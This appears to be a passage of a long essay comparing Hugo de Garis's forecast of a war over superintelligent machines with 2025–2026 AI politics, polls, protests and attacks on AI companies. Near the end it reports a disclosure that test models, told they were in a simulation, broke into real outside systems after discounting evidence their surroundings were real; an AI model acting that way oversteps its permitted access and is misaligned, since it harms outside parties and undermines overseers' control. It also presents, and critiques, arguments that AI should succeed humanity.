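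He set out his reasoning in 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either by AI or by people whom AI has augmented.

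Step 4 is plausible even though the cleverest people seldom govern countries. People differ little in intelligence, and chimpanzees, who are stronger than we are, have no say in what happens to their forests. Step 1 is weaker. Steps 2 and 3 hold only if the research continues, and a few states that control the necessary chips could agree to stop it without a world government. Sutton campaigns against such agreements. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he argues for decentralised cooperation and against "centralized control based on fear/safety". If succession is inevitable only because people fail to coordinate, he is helping to make it inevitable by opposing these agreements.

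Sutton argues separately that succession would be good, or at least that people should be open to it. He divides the history of the universe into four great stages: stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. He thinks people should be proud to have started the fourth, and says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel objected that kinship is little reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to give it to them. He added that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming. Sutton replied that most people have never had much control over the world, that humanity's record is poor, and that people who insist on their own plan for the future end up fighting one another over it.

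That last remark can be read as an answer to de Garis. If nobody tried to control the distant future, Cosmists and Terrans would have nothing to fight about. But although the advice sounds neutral, it favors the Cosmists, because Terrans who do nothing get the future the Cosmists want.

Sutton also wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which de Garis's Cosmists do not require. This is hard to reconcile with inevitability. People's consent to living alongside their successors means little unless they can also refuse, and protecting those who refuse would require someone able to restrain the successors. But Sutton is wary of restraint. At a University of Toronto event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he cautioned against holding AIs in an inferior position, because they might eventually assert their place as our successors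 anyway.

He is confident partly because he believes we understand the minds we design, unlike those of our children. But AI developers in 2026 can explain only part of what their systems do.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a half-joking Twitter announcement by someone calling himself Beff Jezos. In 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and many of whom worry about AI. In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord (2022), also a pseudonym, published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

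They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture usable energy and turn it into waste heat. In their view, living things do this better than rocks, intelligent ones better still, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that does it on the scale of a civilisation. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow its "will" by speeding up civilisation's growth. Most of the available energy lies beyond the solar system, and Jezos, at least, thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach it.

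The founders say they have "no particular allegiance" to biology as the basis of life and thought. They expect people to come to see human-centred views much as we now see the belief that the sun circles the Earth. They add that we would not exist if every ancestral species had feared new branches. De Garis makes the same point with his story about the visitor and the bacteria.

It also has the same weakness. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, points out in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the physics comes from a speculative theory by Jeremy England, and that Verdon moves from what happens to what ought to happen. Even if England's theory is right, it doesn't show what we ought to do. For example, a forest fire turns usable energy into waste heat much faster than the forest did, but that isn't a reason to burn down forests.

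The founders argue against central control by citing a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says roughly that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Many competing firms trying different things should therefore adapt faster than an industry that regulators have made uniform. This is often true, but it depends on the other firms surviving when some fail. If a single failure can kill everyone, more experiments increase the danger. If each of a hundred laboratories independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%.

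Accelerationists have two replies. The first is that a thousand good AIs would stop a bad one, an argument Torres compares to the gun lobby's case for armed citizens. It works if defence is about as easy as attack, which is doubtful for something like an engineered plague. The second is that the danger does not exist. Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero".

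### "It serves us"

Verdon differs from de Garis in giving that number. Cosmists want artilects even though they believe the machines may well exterminate humanity, while most accelerationists want AI because they think it will be good for people.

The investor Marc Andreessen, the richest of the movement's well-known supporters, goes furthest in this direction. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls the combination of technology and capitalism perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and says it "serves us". *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in *Aeon*, contrasts this with the philosophy of Nick Land, the British thinker who inspired the word "accelerationism". From the 1990s on, Land welcomed a runaway machine economy because he thought it would destroy human self-importance and eventually humanity itself.

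Andreessen also accuses those who would slow AI down of something close to murder, because people will die whom AI could have saved. De Garis expected the Cosmists to make a similar accusation on behalf of gods that nobody had built. Andreessen's charge concerns sick people who already exist, so it deserves an answer in numbers. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a six-month pause delays this by six months. The pause then leads to 5 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, it still saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. The dispute is therefore about how large the risk is and whether a pause would reduce it.

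Accelerationists differ in what they would do if they were convinced that the risk was one in five. Andreessen would have to stop, because his case rests on human benefit, while a Cosmist would carry on. The founders of e/acc might do either. They have repeatedly said that they support work on making AI reliable, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and bayeslord complained about people who claimed otherwise. But the reasoning in their founding text implies that human extinction would matter little if conscious machines went on to fill the galaxy.

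They assume that the machines would be conscious, because they expect unconscious ones to lose the evolutionary competition. They offer no evidence for this. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander worries instead that only a few of the useful ways to process information produce consciousness. He would accept AIs as successors more readily if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, cared about things like art and philosophy, and did not take over by force. He guesses that even Larry Page would want to fight a more advanced alien fleet that planned to kill us all. De Garis ranked artilects above people because of what they could do. Alexander asks what they would be like and how they would treat us. These are better questions, because a machine could have any amount of speed and memory and still have no qualities worth admiring.

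### A letter, a book and a statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If they refused, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". More than a thousand people signed it at first, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The signers wanted time to develop safety rules and expected people to flourish with AI afterwards. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced xAI four months later.

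Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask for much more in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim, which Zweibelson (2026) quotes in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, is that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding would kill us, not that every possible superintelligence would. They use a story about a ladder in the dark to explain why companies will not stop by themselves. Each rung brings a company five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

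A company that counts only its own expected money should climb the ladder as long as the chance of an explosion is below 80%, because a 20% chance of five times its money is worth as much as what it already has. De Garis's "creeping Cosmism" also proceeds by small profitable steps, without anyone deciding to build a god. Yudkowsky and Soares add a reason why nobody would notice the last step in time.

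Their remedy is an international ban, and Yudkowsky has supported a treaty that would allow military strikes on a country that broke it, even at some risk of nuclear war. This resembles the position of de Garis's Terrans, except that the Terrans of 2008 planned to kill Cosmists for what they might do. The treaty would target a data centre, and its owner could avoid the attack by switching it off. That choice makes the threat much more likely to work, since people who will be killed whatever they do have every reason to fight. The danger is that a nuclear power might not believe the attack would end with the data centre.

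In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions match the Terrans' two best arguments, that nobody can calculate the risk and that most people never agreed to it. Terrans want a permanent ban, but someone who thinks scientists will never agree could still sign, alongside people who only want a delay.

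### The camps side by side

| Camp | What it values most | Risk of extinction it accepts | Can anyone stop AI? | Means it endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmists | godlike machines | any | for a while | secret research, and war if attacked |
| Sutton | the growth of intelligence, in any form | accepts replacement, prefers it voluntary | no | open research without central control |
| Founders of e/acc | a larger civilisation that uses more energy | thinks there is almost none | not for long | free markets, open models |
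| Andreessen | human prosperity | thinks there is almost none | yes, at the cost of lives | free markets |
| Builders who warn | human benefit from AI | some, if they can reduce it | they can slow it | testing, regulation, safety research |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | human survival, then a long future | very little | yes, by treaty | a ban, with force as a last resort |
| Terrans | human survival | none | yes | a permanent ban, sabotage, a purge |

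The closest match to de Garis's Cosmists is the small group who welcome humanity's replacement by machines, though they differ in temperament. De Garis described extinction as a terrible consequence that a Cosmist would accept, while Page and Sutton seem to regard succession as a happy event, like children taking over from their parents. Slashdot's extracts describe this as a niche position with influential believers. Its influence depends on whether a few such people can commit everyone else to succession, and someone who runs a large laboratory perhaps can.

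Few people who campaign about superintelligence are true Terrans. Torres may come closest, having supported a moratorium that could be permanent. Torres also once called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, which goes further than the Terrans, who would keep machines such as cleaning robots.

The large middle makes compromise easier than de Garis expected when he forecast a war. Cosmists and Terrans have nothing to bargain over, since one side wants artilects and the other wants none, ever. But people who want superintelligence next year can bargain with people who want it in thirty years over the date and the tests it has to pass first. Most of today's argument is also about how large the risk is, and evidence can change people's minds about that. Compromise could still fail if no test would ever satisfy the cautious side, because accelerationists would then reasonably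 treat "not yet" as "never".

There are Cyborgs too, and the hope of merging with machines has spread well beyond them. Alexander gives a reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on de Garis's enormous numbers. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster and a program playing together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking follow the same course, cyborgs would have an advantage over machines only briefly, and probably before anybody knew how to rewire a brain. But chess is an unusually narrow test, and people might want to merge for reasons other than outperforming machines.

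### People who build it and warn against it

De Garis's scheme has no place for the people who now matter most. According to Metz and colleagues, those who say they are most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it, because they believe only they can do so safely.

The founders of DeepMind took this view in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced one of them, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Hassabis later met Musk, who was planning a colony on Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis told him the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Musk, who had not thought of this, invested in DeepMind. De Garis's plan to send the Cosmists away and keep the Earth for everyone else failed for the same reason.

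Google bought DeepMind, and Musk helped start OpenAI as a counterweight. In 2021 some of OpenAI's researchers, led by Dario Amodei, decided it had become too commercial and founded Anthropic, which later took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. In May 2023 the leaders of all three laboratories signed a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", but the laboratories continued to develop AI.

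Their justification is that somebody will build the machine anyway, so careful people should build it first. Whether this holds depends on how much each new laboratory speeds up the rest. Suppose a careless laboratory has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 10%. If the careful one enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk rises to 22.5%, and it would have been safer for the careful laboratory to stay out. Three laboratories founded partly out of fear have produced a faster race than any of their founders wanted, which suggests that the second case is realistic. But people who know how to make AI safer are now in a position to do so, and to tell governments what they have seen.

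Private promises have not slowed the AI race. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted him to build AI for humanity's benefit. Investors and employees forced them to reinstate him within five days.

Some builders have also argued for government regulation. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted to work with the government to prevent problems, and Truthdig counts him among those who think the government must regulate attempts to build AGI. According to Zweibelson, Amodei hopes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will fit a century of discoveries into a decade or less, and he wants democracies to set the terms on which it arrives.

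This is far from a Terran policy. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the harm from AI, not to pause its development. Suppose a law made every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. If a laboratory would otherwise produce such a model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. Progress would still be very fast, but inspectors could examine each model before it began to design its successor, which was the step de Garis feared most in 1989. A rule that binds every competitor also removes the excuse that a rival will go ahead, though only for laboratories within the law's reach.

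A company that is already ahead may benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. According to The New Atlantis, some onlookers suspect the large laboratories of seeking "regulatory capture", which means getting regulators to serve the companies they oversee. The suspicion is reasonable, but a self-interested proposal can still be good, and the test is whether its rules would catch a dangerous model.

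De Garis was an early member of this group, though his scheme leaves it out. He never said that the artificial brains he was building would be safer than other people's. His excuse was that the danger was decades away, but the builders of 2026 cannot use that excuse.

Slowing AI down could also make the war de Garis forecast more likely, because angry people would have the years of warning they needed to form camps. But that is a poor reason to hurry, since delay also gives researchers more time to make the machines safe. If the machines are built too quickly for anyone to object, researchers may not have time to learn how to control them.

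### One cosmic ambition

Torres objects to describing accelerationists and their cautious opponents as opposites, and calls their quarrel a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres writes, the two would be an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from the people who study the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions and exploited workers.

The cautious side here are the longtermists, the part of effective altruism most concerned with the distant future. Like the accelerationists, they hope civilisation will spread through the galaxy, expect much of it to consist of digital minds, and think failing to get there would be a catastrophe. The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill has written that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Verdon says the two movements agree on quite a few things. Torres and the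 AI researcher Timnit Gebru put both into a bundle of seven ideologies they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. More recently, Torres has argued that many Silicon Valley leaders have "human extinctionist preferences", as Jacobin (2025) reports.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would startle most people, such as the belief that minds descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties agree about elections and free speech, but would learn little from this about their quarrels. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of people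 worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual, since people who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about AI and others will worry about the climate.

Torres is right that, in the long run, someone who wants biological humans to remain the most capable beings on Earth has little to gain from either side, and "pause" can sound more protective than it is. Brennan is right that the label is a poor guide to how any particular person will behave. The charge of wanting extinction also depends on whether digital descendants count as human. Torres counts their arrival as our extinction, while many of the people accused see it as our future. The charge has some force against Page and Sutton, but much less against people who are trying to stop a machine from killing everybody.

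People who share an ambition can still fight over it, as Catholics and Protestants fought for more than a century over how to reach the heaven they both believed in. But the shared ambition does affect who would be fighting. De Garis expected a war between people who wanted godlike machines and people who did not. If Torres is right, the most vocal people on both sides of the current argument want such machines, and those who don't have hardly joined it.

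### Who has cited de Garis

Few participants in today's debate mention de Garis. Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism, cites him most clearly in *Countdown to Gigadeath*, where he applies the forecast to the rivalry between the United States and China. Allen quotes de Garis's 2005 book, explains the two camps, and calls the future it describes the most gruesome that any transhumanist has imagined, and also the most honest. He lists de Garis with Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Goertzel among the AI builders who warn of its dangers.

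Allen suggests that the forecast may matter most for its influence on Chinese technologists, since de Garis taught in Wuhan and Xiamen. His best example is Huang Tiejun, the dean of an AI academy in Beijing, who told a conference that humans evolve too slowly and asked, "Why stop?" This is a Cosmist view, but Allen does not show that Huang got it from de Garis, and Moravec and others had published similar ideas long before.

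Ben Zweibelson, who directs a strategy group at the US Space Command, divides opinion about AI into three "tribes": boomers, who think it will remain an ordinary tool; doomers, who expect it to destroy or enslave us; and groomers, who think nobody can stop it but hope to prepare carefully. He warns that a country might launch a nuclear first strike on a rival about to achieve superhuman AI, because it would never get another chance. De Garis's Terrans face the same deadline, but they are believers in a cause rather than governments. Zweibelson shows no sign of borrowing from de Garis, whom he does not mention; his sources are Nick Bostrom and other recent writers. Unlike the Cosmists and Terrans, who want different things, his tribes disagree mainly about what will happen.

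The founders of e/acc credit England and Land. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) calls himself a cosmist and says that giving life to a superior species would be "a beautiful destiny". He traces his cosmism to the Russian philosophers and names Goertzel, but not de Garis, as an ally. He hopes that our digital children will take us with them, and would like an e/acc "with a human face". The "cosmism" in TESCREAL also descends from the Russian philosophers, and Brennan treats it as nearly a synonym for extropianism.

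Accelerationists and pause campaigners apparently reached divisions similar to de Garis's without him. This is stronger evidence that the dilemma is a natural one than if they had copied him. Their views are not fully independent of his, though, because most of them grew up with the same science fiction and futurist authors. Prisco describes e/acc as an updated extropianism, and members of the Extropians mailing list were discussing Cosmists and Terrans in 1997.

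Yudkowsky is the present-day leader most firmly linked to de Garis's forecast, through that list. He joked there about the two teams in 1999, when he still wanted to build AI. By 2025 he wanted it banned, but the reasons he gives come from his own work on why a machine's goals go wrong, with no visible influence from the artilect war.

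## The predictions set against opinion and events up to December 2026

De Garis gathered some evidence himself about how people would divide over artilects. At the end of his talks, he asked the audience to vote yes or no on whether they personally wanted humanity to build "these godlike massively intelligent machines", even though the machines "might decide, in a highly advanced form, to wipe out humanity". He had expected about 10% to vote yes, but he was still reporting in 2008 that between 40% and 60% usually did.

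De Garis does not say how many votes he held or how many people took part, but luck is a poor explanation for such a large surprise. If one person in ten is a Cosmist, a random group of 100 people will almost never contain 40 of them. Luck can explain the differences between lectures, because if opinion is evenly divided, more than nine in ten random groups of 100 will contain between 40 and 60 Cosmists.

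His audiences were not random, though, and people who go to a talk about building artificial brains probably like the idea more than most. They had also just heard a Cosmist describe godlike machines, and de Garis could have measured the effect of the talk by asking the question beforehand as well. Voting yes had no consequences, since nobody in the room was about to build an artilect. But the question's wording was also unfavorable to the Cosmists, because it mentioned extermination and none of the benefits. The votes are decent evidence that Cosmism can appeal to more than a few eccentrics once people have heard the case for it.

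De Garis thought the even split would make the war "all the more divisive and bitter". But a hundred people who could each have gone either way can produce the same 50/50 vote as fifty fanatical Cosmists and fifty fanatical Terrans, and they would probably not fight over the question as the fanatics might. De Garis himself noticed that most people in his audiences were, like him, highly ambivalent.

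De Garis did not treat the votes as a forecast of what everyone would think. In the 2001 manuscript, he wrote that his "gut feeling" was that most people would side with the Terrans when it really mattered, because fear is so powerful. But he rejected the idea that the Terrans might stamp out the Cosmists quickly and easily, partly because he expected the two camps to become aware of the problem "in roughly equal numbers". Both expectations could be right if people start out evenly divided and then turn Terran as the machines get closer to being built. But that would make a quick Terran victory more likely and a long war between equals less likely.

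### What Americans told pollsters

Professional surveys avoid some of these problems because pollsters try to reach people who never go to lectures about artificial brains. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey about superhuman AI with its October 2025 call for a ban. Two more surveys followed in September 2026, as public worry about AI grew. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research produced a survey that Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

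| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it can be safe and controlled |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | the speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast; about a quarter about right; 8% too slow |
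| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, results published 30 September 2026 | what US companies should do about powerful AI | 30% stop until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% slow down |

The first row's split between 30% and 34% comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The 30% who never want superhuman AI are Terrans by de Garis's definition. The next 34% are not, but most of them would probably have voted no in his lecture hall. He asked people to accept the risk, and they want it removed first. Together, the two groups make nearly two thirds against building. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and some of them may doubt there is any danger, which would make them optimists rather than Cosmists. De Garis's original guess of 10% was probably closer to general opinion than the votes at his lectures were.

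The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its question was easy to agree with, because few people will tell a pollster that they want a dangerous machine before anyone has shown it to be safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, also overstated the result when he said in the institute's announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the option that 5% chose, which would include people with no opinion.

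The two later surveys came from pollsters with no such campaign, and they found similar attitudes. The figure of 64% appears twice but measures different things. A person can think that AI is developing too fast because it threatens her job, without thinking about superintelligence at all. Quinnipiac found that, among people who wanted restraint, many more wanted to slow AI down than to pause or stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found the same preference.

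Quinnipiac also asked about the Terrans' main fear, that future AI could threaten human survival. This concerned 73% of Americans, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. A Terran ban would help against both dangers, but people who mainly fear human misuse might accept controls on who gets the machines instead.

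None of this shows how strongly people feel. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not care enough to write a letter, let alone fight a war. The surveys do show that the disagreement exists within both main US parties, since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. That makes it harder for either side to turn one whole party against the other. The surveys don't measure opinion in other countries, and opinion in China matters as much to de Garis's forecast as opinion in the United States.

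### Machines that talk better every year

De Garis also predicted the sequence of events leading to war, and several of the early steps have happened at least in part. This is weak evidence that the later steps will follow, because other technologies have gone through similar stages without a war. In the 1990s and 2000s, many Europeans distrusted genetically modified crops. Activists tore up test fields, the European Union stopped approving new varieties for several years, and the United States challenged the policy at the World Trade Organization, but the dispute did not lead to war. If disputes that end peacefully usually begin with the same steps, seeing those steps should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of war very much.

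De Garis's forecast begins with public unease, which has happened. He expected conversational machines to start as "amusing toys" with the understanding of a small child. People would joke about their mistakes, then stop joking as the machines spoke and understood better each year. He imagined household robots rather than programs on a phone, but otherwise this describes well what chatbots did to public opinion after 2022.

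He also thought most politicians would treat the subject as science fiction until their voters took it up, and that priests would raise it from the pulpit. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. The Pope's adviser on AI backed the call for a ban in October 2025, as did five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, according to the headline of Transformer's article, Meghan Markle and Steve Bannon.

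In 2001 de Garis thought the subject would pass from academics to the general public "within only a few years", but it took more than twenty. The head start he expected researchers to have over the public has shrunk, since AI companies now often release a model within months of finishing it.

### The midterms

In the 2008 version, people form political parties around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. That has not happened in the United States, where the same two parties still dominate. But donors and campaign groups have begun to take sides on the question, so the prediction has partly come true.

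The November 2026 midterm elections were the first large test. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups campaigning for safety did well. The Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed in its article on the proposed ban, so Transformer's view of which groups succeeded deserves some caution. Its finding that AI decided few races is easier to trust, because a publication close to the safety campaign would have reason to exaggerate AI's importance.

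Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. The step De Garis predicted could still happen without new parties if one existing party came to favor restraint and the other speed. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast could be the start of such a split. At present, though, a Republican politician who wanted only to speed AI up would disagree with most Republicans.

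### Jobs, electricity and children

According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), candidates of both parties also campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues drives events in de Garis's scenarios. The closest he comes is a stock market shock that puts millions of people out of work, which he mentions only as one of several possible accidents.

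In his account, all three subjects tended to help the machines. He thought robots would free people from boring, dirty and dangerous work, and that politicians responsible for employment would hesitate to ban an industry on which the economy depended. He listed teaching machines and babysitting robots among the products that would make the industry popular. He also expected computers that produced almost no heat, so he had little reason to imagine a town complaining about a data centre's electricity use.

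Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, gave Ortutay and Sanders a good example of the worry about jobs that de Garis missed. Theusch imagines self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night, and expects that his own job could be among those lost. A machine that can drive a truck would be reason enough for him to want AI to slow down, whether or not he believes in artilects.

Disputes over electricity bills, jobs and chatbots are easier to settle than the one de Garis had in mind. A company can pay for its own power station, a government can support drivers who lose their jobs, and a law can set a minimum age for chatbots, but nobody can compensate humanity for its extinction. If AI politics remains mostly about bills and jobs, it will probably look like other economic politics, which is often angry but seldom leads to civil war.

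These worries could help the Terrans or distract from their cause. A truck driver and a Terran might vote for the same ban for different reasons, which would give the Terrans the majority that de Garis expected fear alone to provide. But politicians might satisfy the driver with a new job and cheaper electricity, without restricting superintelligence. Voters have not yet had to choose between protecting workers and controlling AI. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers.

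### Attacks and threats

De Garis expected what he called the "frenetic fringe" to start the sabotage and assassinations in his scenarios. Attacks and threats of this kind have begun, though on a much smaller scale.

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a firebomb. Prosecutors charged a man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. In *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) write that officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the defendant's mental health emerged at a hearing in July.

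In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and even two attackers would be far from an organised movement.

Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn somebody, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children as punishment for what he believed was a theft. Ellis and colleagues found records of several other threats against staff at Anthropic and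 OpenAI, and report that executives across the industry are reconsidering their security.

The motives in these cases differ widely. The manifesto suggests a political aim, but the job applicant seems to have had a private grievance. In a later case, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking after growing frustrated with Claude's answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Counting everyone who threatens an AI company as a Terran would greatly exaggerate the size of the movement.

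The closest match to Terran sabotage came in September 2026. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to "Burn the Data Centers". Several people acted together and targeted the laboratory for what it builds, but this was a single raid, and they attacked property.

The main campaign groups reject violence. PauseAI, an international network that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, requires its protesters to be peaceful. Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, calls its method nonviolent civil resistance. Yudkowsky wants governments to use force if necessary to uphold a treaty, but he opposes violence by private citizens. In de Garis's forecast, Terran organisations plan the killing themselves.

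These groups also have a practical reason to stay peaceful. Most Americans want AI to slow down, so the campaigners can hope to win elections, and a murder would lose them support. That reason gets weaker if people stop believing that elections can change anything. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause, but a majority still expected somebody to develop superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Experts on extremism think this kind of fatalism is dangerous, because presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) describes the spread of such ideas.

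De Garis contributed to this fatalism in a small way by writing of "a kind of cosmic inevitability" about the rise of the artilect. The executives who now say that nobody can stop AI have far larger audiences. If the experts are right, these executives would be safer persuading people that voters can still decide what happens.

### Trouble during testing

De Garis next used Murphy's law to predict a serious accident that would turn the public against the machines. He expected careful testing to keep the first such accident out of people's homes.

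Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

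These cases resemble an argument de Garis gave the Terrans, that factory tests could themselves be dangerous. They also resemble what he called "partial disasters", in which a machine is capable enough to be threatening but not to escape human control permanently. The models of 2026 were doing their assigned job in the wrong place, which is less sinister than a machine following plans of its own.

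The step he predicted has only partly happened, because nothing so far matches the poisonings and runaway soldier robots he imagined. The public also did not turn as sharply as he expected. In September 2026, Quinnipiac's pollsters found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had hardly changed since March, before the companies disclosed any of these incidents. But the question was about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fears about survival. Few people may have heard of the incidents, or those who had may already have been worried.

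### A ban in Congress

De Garis expected that, after the incident, the United Nations would try to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence. The closest step by December 2026 was a bill in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

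The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. This is one answer to a problem de Garis left open, how to draw a line without a scale of machine intelligence. A machine's capabilities are easier to check than its intelligence, but somebody has to choose which ones to list. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the magazine Reason (2026) objects that the bill would ban existing systems. A Terran might want that, because a line drawn just above today's machines leaves no margin for error. But a law that bans products people already use will have many more opponents than one that bans machines nobody has built.

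In November Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and described it as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target the step that worried de Garis most in 1989. It may be more likely to pass because it would leave truck drivers and chatbot users largely unaffected.

Even with new majorities, supporters would have to persuade President Trump to sign a ban or win two-thirds votes in both houses to override his veto. He has argued against slowing AI down, because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The sponsors would also have to reintroduce the bill, since unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

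De Garis expected company leaders to be among the main obstacles, but in September 2026 some leaders of the most advanced AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders report. They have kept building, however, and calling for a slowdown is much easier than accepting a ban. Quinnipiac's pollsters found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

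### Washington and Beijing

De Garis expected military rivalry between the United States and China to keep the research going. This is the last of his early steps that we can compare with events. Trump uses the same reasoning to argue against slowing down, so in that sense the prediction has come true.

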